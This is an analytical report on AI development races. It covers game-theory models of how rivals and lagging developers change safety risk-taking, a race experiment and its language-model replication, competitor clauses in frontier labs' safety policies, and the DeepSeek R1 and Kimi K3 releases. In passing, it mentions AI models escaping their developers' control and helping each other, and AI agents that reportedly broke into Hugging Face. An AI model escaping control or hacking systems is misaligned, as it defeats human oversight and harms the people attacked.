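With more rivals, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide whether a player wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for that player however many others die too, so players have less reason to take risks. More rivals also shrink each player's expected share of the prize, so each has a little less to lose, which encourages risk. This second effect is too weak to change the result as long as *π* is no more than 1. At *π* = 1, a player would accept an even gamble between the prize and catastrophe instead of surviving without the prize. Polborn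 thinks almost everyone would refuse that gamble.

In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises linearly with *x*. With *π* at 0.1 and *α* at 3, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7 percent for two players, 6.1 percent for three and 4.5 percent for five. With *α* at 30, the chances are 42, 39 and 32 percent. How decisive an advantage is (*α*) therefore matters far more than whether there are two competitors or three. Maximum recklessness by every player is also always an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the risk by being careful alone.

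In this model, an extra competitor is reassuring only if it wants to win no more than the existing ones do. Suppose a third player with *π* = 0.5 joins two players with *π* = 0.1. The temptation term rises to 0.0952, four times its value for the original pair, and with *α* at 3 the chance of catastrophe rises from 6.7 to 22 percent. The leaders would also take more risk, even though their own preferences had not changed. A small developer whose government badly wants to beat a rival state might have this effect.

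### Why the models disagree

Gan's and Polborn's formulas for the benefit of getting ahead are closely related, although the two papers appear to contradict each other. In Gan's model, the better odds from finishing a month earlier are worth *κ* × (*N* − 1)/*N*² × *π*/(1 + *π*/*N*), where *π* is Π/*B*. This is Polborn's temptation term with *κ* in place of *α*.

One reason for their different results is the size of the prize. Gan sets *π* at 3, which makes the shared term 0.30 for two competitors, 0.33 for three, 0.32 for four and 0.30 for five. It peaks at three instead of two and hardly changes between two and five. At this value of *π*, a laboratory would accept a 75 percent chance of destruction for a 25 percent chance of the prize, rather than survive without it. That is conceivable for a company that considers only its own market value, as Gan's laboratories do, but strange for people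 who value their own lives and everyone else's.

The models also differ in how much danger each competitor thinks it is adding. In Gan's main version, a third laboratory reduces each one's share of the total danger from a half to a third. This accounts for most of the rise in the hurdle from 5.0 to 8.3 percent. If each laboratory were still responsible for half, the hurdle would be 5.5 percent. The danger is not divided this way in Polborn's model, where any player that loosens restrictions beyond the common level raises the risk for everyone by the full amount.

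Gan's alternative version, in which each laboratory has a fixed hazard, seems more realistic for a small developer that trains its own models, because OpenAI's models do not become less dangerous when a company in Seoul builds one too. Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is also doubtful when several companies are running powerful systems at once. Without that assumption and the one Gan's alternative drops, the argument that a larger number of competitors by itself makes the leaders less careful is fairly weak. The fixed-pool argument of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues applies separately if the newcomer takes resources that the leaders would have used.

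### A third developer that is behind

These models mostly treat an extra competitor as an equal, which a small developer eight months behind the leaders is not. Armstrong and colleagues draw every team's capability from the same range, Gan compares equally advanced laboratories, and Polborn lets any player match the others by loosening its own restrictions.

Gan's contest formula can represent an extra competitor, though his paper does not report this calculation. If two leaders are level and a third developer will finish *d* months later, each leader wins with probability *p* = 1/(2 + exp(−*κd*)). Finishing a month sooner improves a leader's odds, which raises its expected payoff by *κ*Π*p*(1 − *p*)/(Π*p* + *B*), leaving out the discount rate. The table holds all other finishing dates fixed and also shows the case of a single leader with one follower.

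| Follower's lag | Leader's gain per month of speed, two level leaders | Leader's gain per month of speed, one leader |
|---|---|---|
| No follower | 2.25% | 0% |
| 48 months | 2.27% | 0.15% |
| 24 months | 2.35% | 0.77% |
| 12 months | 2.43% | 1.48% |
| 8 months | 2.47% | 1.75% |
| Level | 2.50% | 2.25% |

When two leaders are level, a third developer adds little to their incentive to hurry. Even if it caught up, each leader's gain from speed would rise by only about a ninth. But if a leader has no other rival, a follower eight months behind creates more than three-quarters of the incentive to hurry that an equal rival would.

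In the public-information case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team known to be in third place has no effect. With one leader and one follower, halving the gap between them halves the leader's safety, unless the gap was initially large enough for the leader to be fully safe.

We can also roughly estimate the effect on speed. Suppose that each leader is responsible for half the danger before the follower arrives, and that the follower adds its own hazard without reducing theirs. A follower eight months behind then raises each leader's hurdle from 5.0 to 5.4 percent. In Gan's other results, a hurdle of 4.5 percent goes with spending 8 percent of compute on improving models, and 5.0 percent goes with 11 percent. If the pattern continues, a hurdle of 5.4 percent would go with about 14 percent. That increase is noticeable but far smaller than the jump to 50 percent that Gan finds when a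 third, equal laboratory also reduces each one's share of the danger.

These numbers depend on *κ*, which nobody has measured. If being early mattered twice as much, a follower one year behind would increase the leaders' gain by the same proportion as a follower two years behind does in the table. The calculation also fixes the finishing dates, so it ignores that the follower might speed up and the leaders might respond.

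A lagging developer might still affect the leaders by being reckless. In Polborn's model, competitors lose their reason for caution once somebody else has set a higher level of risk. If a lagging developer's system could cause a catastrophe by itself, the leaders might decide that their own restraint no longer protected anyone, even if that developer had no chance of winning. This requires the developer's weaker system to be at least as dangerous as the leaders' stronger ones, which is possible if its safeguards are much worse.

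### Who competes with whom

All four models also assume that every developer competes with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), developers race only against those they are connected to. In each simulated race, a developer either always follows safety precautions or never does. Ignoring them speeds up development but risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Developers tend to copy rivals that earn more.

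Connecting each developer to four neighbours on a grid made almost no difference compared with connecting every developer to all the others. But when a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe development became much less common in short races, where a large prize is within reach. The best-connected developers favoured safety in these races, and others copied them. The benefit almost disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, so it seems to depend on well-connected developers earning more in total.

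The simulations used populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers, far more than there are near the frontier, and did not test the effect of adding a small one. But they suggest that a small developer's influence depends on its connections, and that a well-connected leader has much more influence. In long races, the best-connected developers preferred the unsafe option, but making the single best-connected one always choose the safe option was usually enough to shift the whole population towards safety.

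## When does falling behind make a developer take more risk?

A developer that knows it is behind can give up, keep working with its usual care, or cut corners on safety to try to overtake the leaders. Giving up reduces the pressure on the leaders. Cutting corners may endanger everyone if the harm from an accident would spread beyond the company or country that caused it.

### Why a follower might give up

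Long before AI, economists used models of patent races to study the choice between giving up and carrying on. Suppose two firms pay for research every month, progress is predictable, and whoever finishes first takes the whole prize. The leader can match any increase in effort by the follower, so the follower cannot expect to win and does better to stop paying for research, even if it is only slightly behind. The leader then no longer has to hurry to beat a rival.

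Drew Fudenberg and three colleagues published work of this kind in 1983, as did Christopher Harris and John Vickers in 1985 and 1987. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg co-wrote, lists the subjects of this work as preemption, leapfrogging and the discouragement of laggards. The chance to leapfrog keeps a follower in the race, because if progress depends partly on luck, one discovery may carry the follower past the leader. A follower with a one-in-five chance of such a discovery, competing for a prize worth $10 billion, should be willing to spend up to $2 billion on the attempt.

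An AI developer may also stay in the race because second place still earns money or because a government pays for its work. But the patent models assume that research poses no shared danger, so they cannot show whether a follower that stays in will also become reckless.

### When a follower gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) add that danger in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Their paper is a preliminary draft marked not for citation, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* still listed it as a working paper in September 2026, so its results may change.

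Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each state's knowledge is at stage one, two or three. In every period, each state sees the other's stage and decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. A state that deploys can use the most capable version it knows how to build, or a less capable one it understands better. At the end of the period, each has some chance of moving up a stage. A state at stage three has mastered the technology and can win without risk. Waiting therefore makes deployment safer, but it also gives the rival time.

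A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster, or fail, in which case the race goes on. If both states deploy, the one using the more capable version goes first, and ties are broken at random. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives both states −1. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, *e* is the enmity between the rivals. It lies between 0 and 1, so losing is never as bad as a disaster.

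The important comparison is between a race with one state at stage two and the other at stage one, and a race with both at stage two. For one set of values, Stafford and colleagues map which race is more dangerous but not by how much, so the table below calculates the difference from their rules. In their example, deploying the most capable version available carries an 11 percent risk of disaster per attempt, and deploying the version one stage below carries a 1 percent risk. Each state has a 1 percent chance per period of moving up a stage. The follower's chance of winning per attempt is an illustrative value within the range their assumptions allow. Where more than one equilibrium exists, the table uses the safest, as the paper does.

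| Enmity | Follower's chance of winning per attempt | Chance the race ends in disaster, follower behind | Same, both level at stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 41% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 8% | 8% |

In the fourth row, the follower deploys every period, although each attempt is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. If it waited, it would have about a 3 percent chance of winning, and the chance of disaster would be 7 percent. Deploying every period raises these to 11 and 41 percent. With an enmity of 0.9, winning is worth 0.9 more than losing, but a disaster is only 0.1 worse than losing. The follower therefore gains roughly 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.08 from the better chance of winning and loses 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.034 from the extra risk of disaster.

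With an enmity of 0.5, the follower would gain about 0.04 from the same gamble and lose 0.17, so it waits. With these values, it starts to gamble when enmity reaches about 0.79. As an example, Stafford and colleagues say that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up, but Russia might.

If the follower catches up, it becomes more careful. At stage two it can deploy a system as capable as its old one with a 1 percent risk of disaster instead of 11 percent, so it no longer needs to take a large risk to have a chance of winning. When enmity is high, a level race can therefore be much safer than one with a clear leader.

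In the last row, the follower's technology is too weak to justify the risk of deploying it. Each attempt has a 1 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of disaster, so the follower does not deploy even at an enmity of 0.9. It will deploy only if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. Runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind accept defeat, but those a little way behind may see a shortcut as their only chance.

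Risk can therefore be highest at a moderate lag, depending on how the lag affects the follower's chances. The table varies how well the follower's technology works, not how many months behind it is. In another version of the model, with no perfectly safe final stage, a large gap was more dangerous than a small one when enmity was high and the follower's old technology still worked well. The model predicts that an AI developer eight months behind will be patient, however hostile its government is, if its present system could not win anything decisive against a rival with a better one.

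The follower's own attempts account for about nine-tenths of the danger in the fourth row, and the leader keeps to its safer version throughout. With other values, the leader also deploys its riskiest version, because winning quickly removes the danger that a reckless follower will cause a disaster. If each state's accidents harmed only itself, the leader would lose this reason to hurry, but Stafford and colleagues find that the follower would behave similarly.

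Making the technology slightly safer can also increase the danger. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is only 0.3 and the follower holds back as long as deploying its most capable version carries a risk of between about 17 and 20 percent. If safety research brings the risk just below 17 percent, both states deploy their most capable versions at every stage of the race, and the overall chance of disaster rises. A leader that shares its safety research to calm a race could therefore make disaster more likely. This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who may already be deploying their riskiest versions. A large enough improvement in safety reduces the danger whatever the level of enmity.

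The results with three states are similar, except when two states lead and one follows. At moderate levels of enmity and effectiveness, this arrangement can be safer than a three-way tie or a race with a single leader. When both are high, the three-way tie is safest because no state is left behind with a reason to take more risk. Adding a small developer to a race between two evenly matched leaders could therefore be fairly harmless unless the developer is both desperate and capable.

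### A follower that never stops

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a race between two firms in which only the most advanced system creates danger. A follower can therefore race without adding any, unlike in Stafford and colleagues' model, where a follower can cause a disaster itself. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as possible), and safety work advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety work can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster, which generally increases as that gap widens.

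Development costs nothing in this model, and each firm's profits grow with its own capability, so the follower has no reason to give up. When the firms manage to restrain themselves, the follower still races until it draws level. The leader races until it is a chosen distance, possibly zero, ahead of safety work, then stops until safety work or its rival catches up. If safety work is too far behind at the start, the leader never stops.

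The follower's lag limits how long the leader can pause alone. If capability is measured in months of full-speed development, the leader's lead shrinks by one month for each month it pauses. If the leader is *D* months ahead of safety work, and safety work advances at a fraction *g* of full speed, safety work needs *D*/*g* months to catch up. The leader can pause that long and still be ahead only if the follower's lag is greater than *D*/*g* months. In the table, the leader is four months ahead of safety work, which advances at half of full speed, so the leader needs an eight-month pause.

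| Follower's lag when the leader stops | When the follower draws level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | After 2 months | Both must wait another 6 months for safety |
| 4 months | After 4 months | Both must wait another 4 months |
| 8 months | After 8 months | Safety work catches up at the same moment |
| 12 months | After 16 months | The leader resumes at half speed after 8 months, with a 4-month lead that lasts 8 months more |

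The last row shows that even a long lag does not protect the lead indefinitely, because a leader that moves only as fast as safety allows loses half a month of its lead every month to a follower going at full speed.

The model may overestimate how fast a small developer would close the gap, because it assumes both firms have the same top speed. If the follower could reach only half that speed on its own, an eight-month lag would last sixteen months. Gan's model, in which the follower learns partly from the leader, also suggests this.

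Whether the leader would let itself be caught depends on what it expects the follower to do next. In one of the paper's examples, the leader starts exactly at the limit of what is safe, with a small lead. If it races, its expected profits are worth 0.345 times its initial rate of profit. If it slows to a safe pace but the follower keeps racing after drawing level, the value is 0.340, so slowing down is not worthwhile. If the follower also adopts the safe pace when it draws level, the paper's formulas give about 0.370, so the leader does better by giving up its lead.

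In this model, a follower can obstruct a pause by being too slow as well as too fast. Both firms settle into a safe pace only once they are level, so a slow follower delays that point and makes waiting less attractive to the leader.

The two models differ on whether a lagging developer is dangerous, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about which systems could cause a catastrophe. If only frontier systems could, a follower's speed would matter because of how the leader responds to it. If somewhat older systems could too, the follower's own caution would also matter. The second assumption seems to fit better when the leaders have already reached a dangerous capability, because a follower that reaches it later with poor safeguards adds a new source of risk.

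### What rivals know about each other

A leader can respond to a follower's lag only if it knows roughly how large the lag is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines what happens when firms can see each other's models only after release. Two firms start level and agree, in effect, to advance at the speed of safety work, which is a fraction *g* of racing speed. If one secretly races instead, and models stay hidden for *L* months, it builds a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L* months before its rival notices. If safety work advances at half of racing speed and models stay hidden for six months, the lead is three months.

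Restraint fails whatever the delay when the danger is low, but can survive any delay when the danger is high enough. In between, the firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay is short enough, because a longer one makes cheating more profitable. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by reporting progress before release. A follower could also benefit, since a leader that knew the follower was not secretly catching up would have less reason to rush.

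*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can stop racing but can never restart. Each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the news arrives slowly enough, both firms may race until a disaster occurs, because stopping first gives up profits without getting the other firm to stop in time.

Each firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop. In the case that Fudenberg and Koh examine, very low trust always leads to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. Faster detection can then make matters worse at first, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and neither wants to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, the firms may again stop at once. These firms are equally capable, so the results apply only indirectly to small developers,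 but they suggest that a leader might ignore a follower's promise to stop if the leader could not check it quickly.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) compares races in which two developers know each other's capability with races in which each knows only its own. Developers compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners when they discover they are close, because a small improvement could decide who wins.

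In Armstrong and colleagues' model, making capabilities public could raise the chance of disaster. Emery and colleagues find that this happens only when a small advantage almost guarantees victory, as it does in that model. If luck plays a larger part, public information is often safer, because only closely matched developers still have a strong reason to cut corners and the others invest more in safety. If capabilities remain private, developers don't know how closely matched they are, so they continue to take risks that they might have recognised as pointless had capabilities been public.

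Emery and colleagues also relax the assumption that all the danger comes from the winner's system. The race becomes riskier as the loser contributes more to the danger, because losers tend to be the less capable developers, which take fewer safety precautions. Each developer also relies partly on its rival's precautions and so takes fewer of its own. Both effects matter for small developers if their weaker systems can cause serious harm.

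This paper is also a preliminary draft marked not for citation. Its published successor appears to be a 2024 article by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* on uncertainty and risk in international technology races.

### What people do when they fall behind

The evidence in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is weaker than the title suggests. Volunteers recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 more points that round than Safe, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level.

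At the end of the game, a player who won or tied for first could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds, for example, had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

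Both of the main predictions the researchers registered before the experiment failed. They expected players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent to play more safely than those facing 60 percent, but found no significant difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The findings about falling behind came from later exploratory analysis. Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the regressions used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was players' tendency to copy their opponents. In the fullest specification, the coefficient for an Unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round was 0.607 (*p* = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level, the odds of choosing Unsafe were therefore 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

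The coefficient for race position was −0.296 (*p* = 0.048), so when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. Estimates for the other cases require adding the paper's interaction terms.

| Previous round | Change in odds of choosing Unsafe, per step behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | +34% |
| Player chose Safe, opponent chose Unsafe | +8% |
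| Player chose Unsafe, opponent chose Safe | −16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | −19% |

If these estimates are right, players who were behind were therefore less likely to repeat an Unsafe choice than players who were ahead. The estimates are uncertain, and even the first depends on which terms the model includes. When the researchers left out each player's first-round choice, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). In models without interactions, it was slightly positive and not significant at the 5 percent level. In the analysis they had registered in advance, neither race position (*p* = 0.064) nor the opponent's last move (*p* = 0.057) quite reached that level.

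It is also hard to infer cause and effect from the results. Choosing Unsafe moves a player forward, so habitual risk-takers tend to be ahead, which could hide the effect of falling behind or make it appear reversed. The rules may also have encouraged losing players to choose Unsafe, because the setback could not affect anyone who finished second. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, the follower suffers from any disaster it causes.

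In the experiment, a setback harmed only the player who took the risk. The experiment therefore leaves out the main reason for a developer to worry about a rival's accidents, which is that one could destroy the developer too. It also leaves out the leader's motive to win before the follower causes an accident. The players were not AI developers and had no investors or government to answer to. The experiment offers some evidence that people copy a rival's risky choices, and much weaker evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

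In a follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. The team included both of the original experiment's researchers. They refitted the original regression to the same human data and got almost identical coefficients, which confirms the calculation but adds no new evidence of the effect. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

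The models responded differently to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 percent of its decisions when leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when last. When Pham and colleagues told it to play an executive with a large appetite for risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). They suspect this is because choosing Unsafe puts a player in the lead, rather than because leading makes it take more risk. Another model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time whatever its position, unless given a persona.

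It is also unclear how well language models follow the race. Pham and colleagues tested how well one more model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 37 percent of those that required working out the current state of play and 22 percent of those about how a round would change that state. A model with this difficulty could be behind and choose Unsafe without having worked out that it was behind.

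## Do leading developers change course because of smaller ones?

In theory, when two leading developers are tied, a third developer far behind them gives them only slightly more reason to hurry. Yet most of the largest developers have written rules for responding to rivals with weaker safeguards, and those rules make no exception for small rivals. The leaders' behaviour after a trailing developer's release is also evidence, but it is harder to interpret because the leaders were already racing each other.

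### What the safety policies allow

A competitor clause in a developer's safety policy lets the developer relax its safeguards because of what a rival has done. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety policy for their most capable models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the London-based Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of these policies referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models.

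The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The row for Meta describes its February 2025 framework, which Williams and colleagues quote.

| Developer | Whose conduct matters | What may change | Would a small developer count? |
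|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another frontier developer whose model passes one of OpenAI's danger thresholds without comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires in that area | Yes, if its model passes the threshold |
| Anthropic | Any competitor that has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research | Anthropic's promise to delay until it can show that the risk is contained | Yes, if it is close enough behind |
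| Google DeepMind | Developers of similarly capable models | Protection against misuse, and security of the weights | Yes, especially if it publishes weights |
| Meta | Anyone whose model could enable the same catastrophe | Whether Meta's own model counts as a critical risk | Yes |
| xAI | Nobody, in its rules for accepting risk | Nothing | No |

OpenAI has a High threshold for models that significantly increase an existing danger and a Critical threshold for models that could create a new kind of danger. If another developer reaches either threshold without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider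 releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. That report is roughly right but leaves out these conditions.

The thresholds stay fixed as frontier models improve. A careless developer eight months behind OpenAI could therefore trigger the clause when OpenAI already had a much stronger model that was still short of Critical. Both models would count as High, although relaxing the safeguards on the stronger one could be far more dangerous. The condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from doing that, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

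A follower could also influence OpenAI less visibly. When OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including those of other companies. OpenAI does not apply the competitor clause's conditions to this judgement.

Anthropic's clause was originally much narrower. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could do so if it found that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

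In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes some promises to delay depend on its competitors. Anthropic argues that if only one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a possible rival rather than reacting to an actual one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* mentions another reason, which had little to do with rivals. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could require very burdensome precautions or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to announce it.

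Whatever the capability of its models, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match a competitor's significantly better precautions if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay while it does so. Its promises to delay apply only to what it calls "highly capable" models, which could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. They cover two situations:

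- It has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

A small developer could affect whether Anthropic's promise to wait applies. Suppose Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model, a careful rival is one month behind, and a careless small developer is eight months behind. If eight months does not count as "soon", Anthropic must match the careful rival's precautions before going ahead. If it does count, the promise lapses because of that one careless developer. Anthropic does not say how many months count as "soon" or as a "significant lead".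 A secretive follower might have the same effect even if it were years behind, because Anthropic might lack clear evidence that it was so far behind.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with its rivals, it must publish that comparison. If the comparison plays a major role in the justification, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must both approve.

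Google DeepMind reasons that if similarly capable public models "have few mitigations", its own release probably adds little risk of misuse. An open-weight model from a small developer fits this description well, since users can remove its safeguards. Google DeepMind does not apply this argument to the safeguards it needs before releasing models that could greatly accelerate AI research. But it may accept security for those models' weights that matches what other developers provide for similar models.

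Meta's version affects how the company classifies a model. Meta treats a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model", so a follower's release could take a Meta model out of the critical category. However, Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

xAI's lack of a clause does not make the company more careful. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. These grades also suggest that a leader looking for a rival with weaker safeguards could easily find one. Deciding whether that rival's model was capable enough to count would usually be harder.

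### Why small relaxations add up

The case for competitor clauses is that if a terrorist can already get help from a model without safeguards, strong safeguards on another model may not make the world much safer. Those safeguards still take money and time, and the company that adds them may lose customers to a less careful one.

Williams and colleagues find this reasoning intuitive but doubt that companies can apply it reliably. A company would have to know that the rival's model was as capable as its own, that its safeguards really were weaker, and that matching them would not add much risk. Developers struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter protections although it had not established whether the model needed them. A rival may also keep some of its safeguards secret, so outsiders could underestimate them.

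Two equally capable models with equally weak safeguards can be more dangerous than one. A criminal may not know about the first model, may find it hard to use, or may get further by combining the two if they have different strengths. The first two reasons are particularly relevant to small open-weight developers, whose models can be obscure and may require expensive hardware, whereas a leader's model is available through a familiar website.

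Some harms depend on how many people use a model. Suppose a small developer's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and has 5 million users. If a leading developer with 500 million different users weakened its safeguards to the same level, the number of people exposed would rise to 505 million. The leader would cause almost all of the harm, even though its safeguards would be no weaker than the small developer's.

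Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 percent chance of escaping its developers' control. A second such model would roughly double the risk, and two escaped systems might also help each other, so the existence of one dangerous model is a poor reason to allow another.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate, which Williams and colleagues compare to a frog in slowly heating water. Suppose each company will accept a change that raises the industry's total risk by no more than 5 percent. Each change raises the baseline for the next company's decision. After ten changes, total risk could be 63 percent higher, although every company kept to its limit. A company that compared total risk with a fixed starting point would notice the increase much sooner.

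OpenAI could not use the clause to become the least careful developer, because its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. But the minimum this condition sets still depends on the least careful developer. If a small laboratory removes its safeguards entirely, almost any remaining safeguard at OpenAI would satisfy the condition, and the only other limit would be OpenAI's judgement about overall risk.

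### The DeepSeek R1 release

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is the best-known case of a follower unsettling the leaders. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and DeepSeek published its weights. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Investors wondered whether AI would need as many expensive chips as they had expected.

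| Date in 2025 | Event | How far R1 explains it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 | |
| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate, a data-centre project of up to $500 billion | Hardly at all, since construction in Texas had already begun |
| 23 January | Sam Altman says free users of ChatGPT will get OpenAI's o3-mini | Possibly |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17 percent, wiping about $590 billion off its value | Largely |
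| 27 January | Altman welcomes the competition and promises to "pull up some releases" | Directly |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini | Very little, since Altman had announced the timing on 17 January |
| 6 February | OpenAI shows users more of o3-mini's reasoning | Probably a good deal, since R1 already showed its reasoning |
| April | The US government requires a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chips to China | Partly, since officials had considered this earlier |
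| August | OpenAI publishes its first open-weight language models since 2019 | Probably in part |

Altman's promise to bring releases forward after DeepSeek released R1 is the clearest evidence that a follower can make a leader release models sooner. But OpenAI's next major release, o3-mini, kept to the schedule Altman had given on 17 January, three days before R1 came out. In the same announcement, he thanked the outside researchers who had tested the model's safety, so R1 cannot have caused OpenAI to skip that testing. R1 may have affected who got o3-mini, and it probably affected how much of the model's reasoning they could see. On 31 January, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and the company released open models six months later. These changes affect how OpenAI distributes its models, and they are weak evidence that it developed more capable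 ones faster.

The American government's response was also mixed, in that R1 made officials pay more attention to Chinese AI but did not settle what they would do about it. Donald Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry on the day of the market fall. The Biden administration had announced broad new controls on chip exports a week before R1 appeared, but the Trump administration abandoned them in May, and in July it moved to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again.

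Dario Amodei and OpenAI both used R1 to support positions they already held. On 6 January, two weeks before R1's release, Amodei and the former White House official Matt Pottinger argued in *The Wall Street Journal* for stronger export controls. At the end of the month, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei presented DeepSeek's progress as a reason to keep and strengthen them. In March, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It asked for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material, a freedom it had already been defending in court for more than a year.

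The idea of competitor clauses was already circulating before R1, though R1 may have made them seem more necessary. Anthropic had broadened its own clause three months before the release. Google DeepMind introduced its first one two weeks after the release, and OpenAI followed in April. Much of this timing is explained by a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Google DeepMind and several other companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025.

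### Kimi K3 and the summer of 2026

A more recent comparison is Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, which did much better on benchmarks than in government tests of its hacking ability. A leading developer that had relied on the benchmarks might have concluded that a model that could hack about as well as its own was already publicly available, and that its own cyber safeguards no longer mattered much. Williams and colleagues worry about this kind of mistake.

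OpenAI's main policy change that summer slowed it down, although a follower's release might have been expected to speed it up. The change was a response to an accident of its own and was unrelated to Kimi K3. In August, after its AI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its *Preparedness Framework* with stricter safeguards. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said that affected teams could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements.

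Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke of the urgency of preparing "for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", Business Today reports. He treated the prospect of other developers catching up as a reason to improve defences, and did not suggest in this remark that OpenAI should race ahead.

Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models in September, which may have been a response to the followers in general but are hard to attribute to Kimi K3 in particular. Several other low-cost Chinese models were on the market at the time, and the two companies were also competing with each other for the same customers.

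### Are the leaders really racing each other?

The leaders may instead respond mainly to one another and mention followers as a convenient justification. Some evidence supports this. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. This was a larger and faster change of priorities than any OpenAI is known to have made because of R1.

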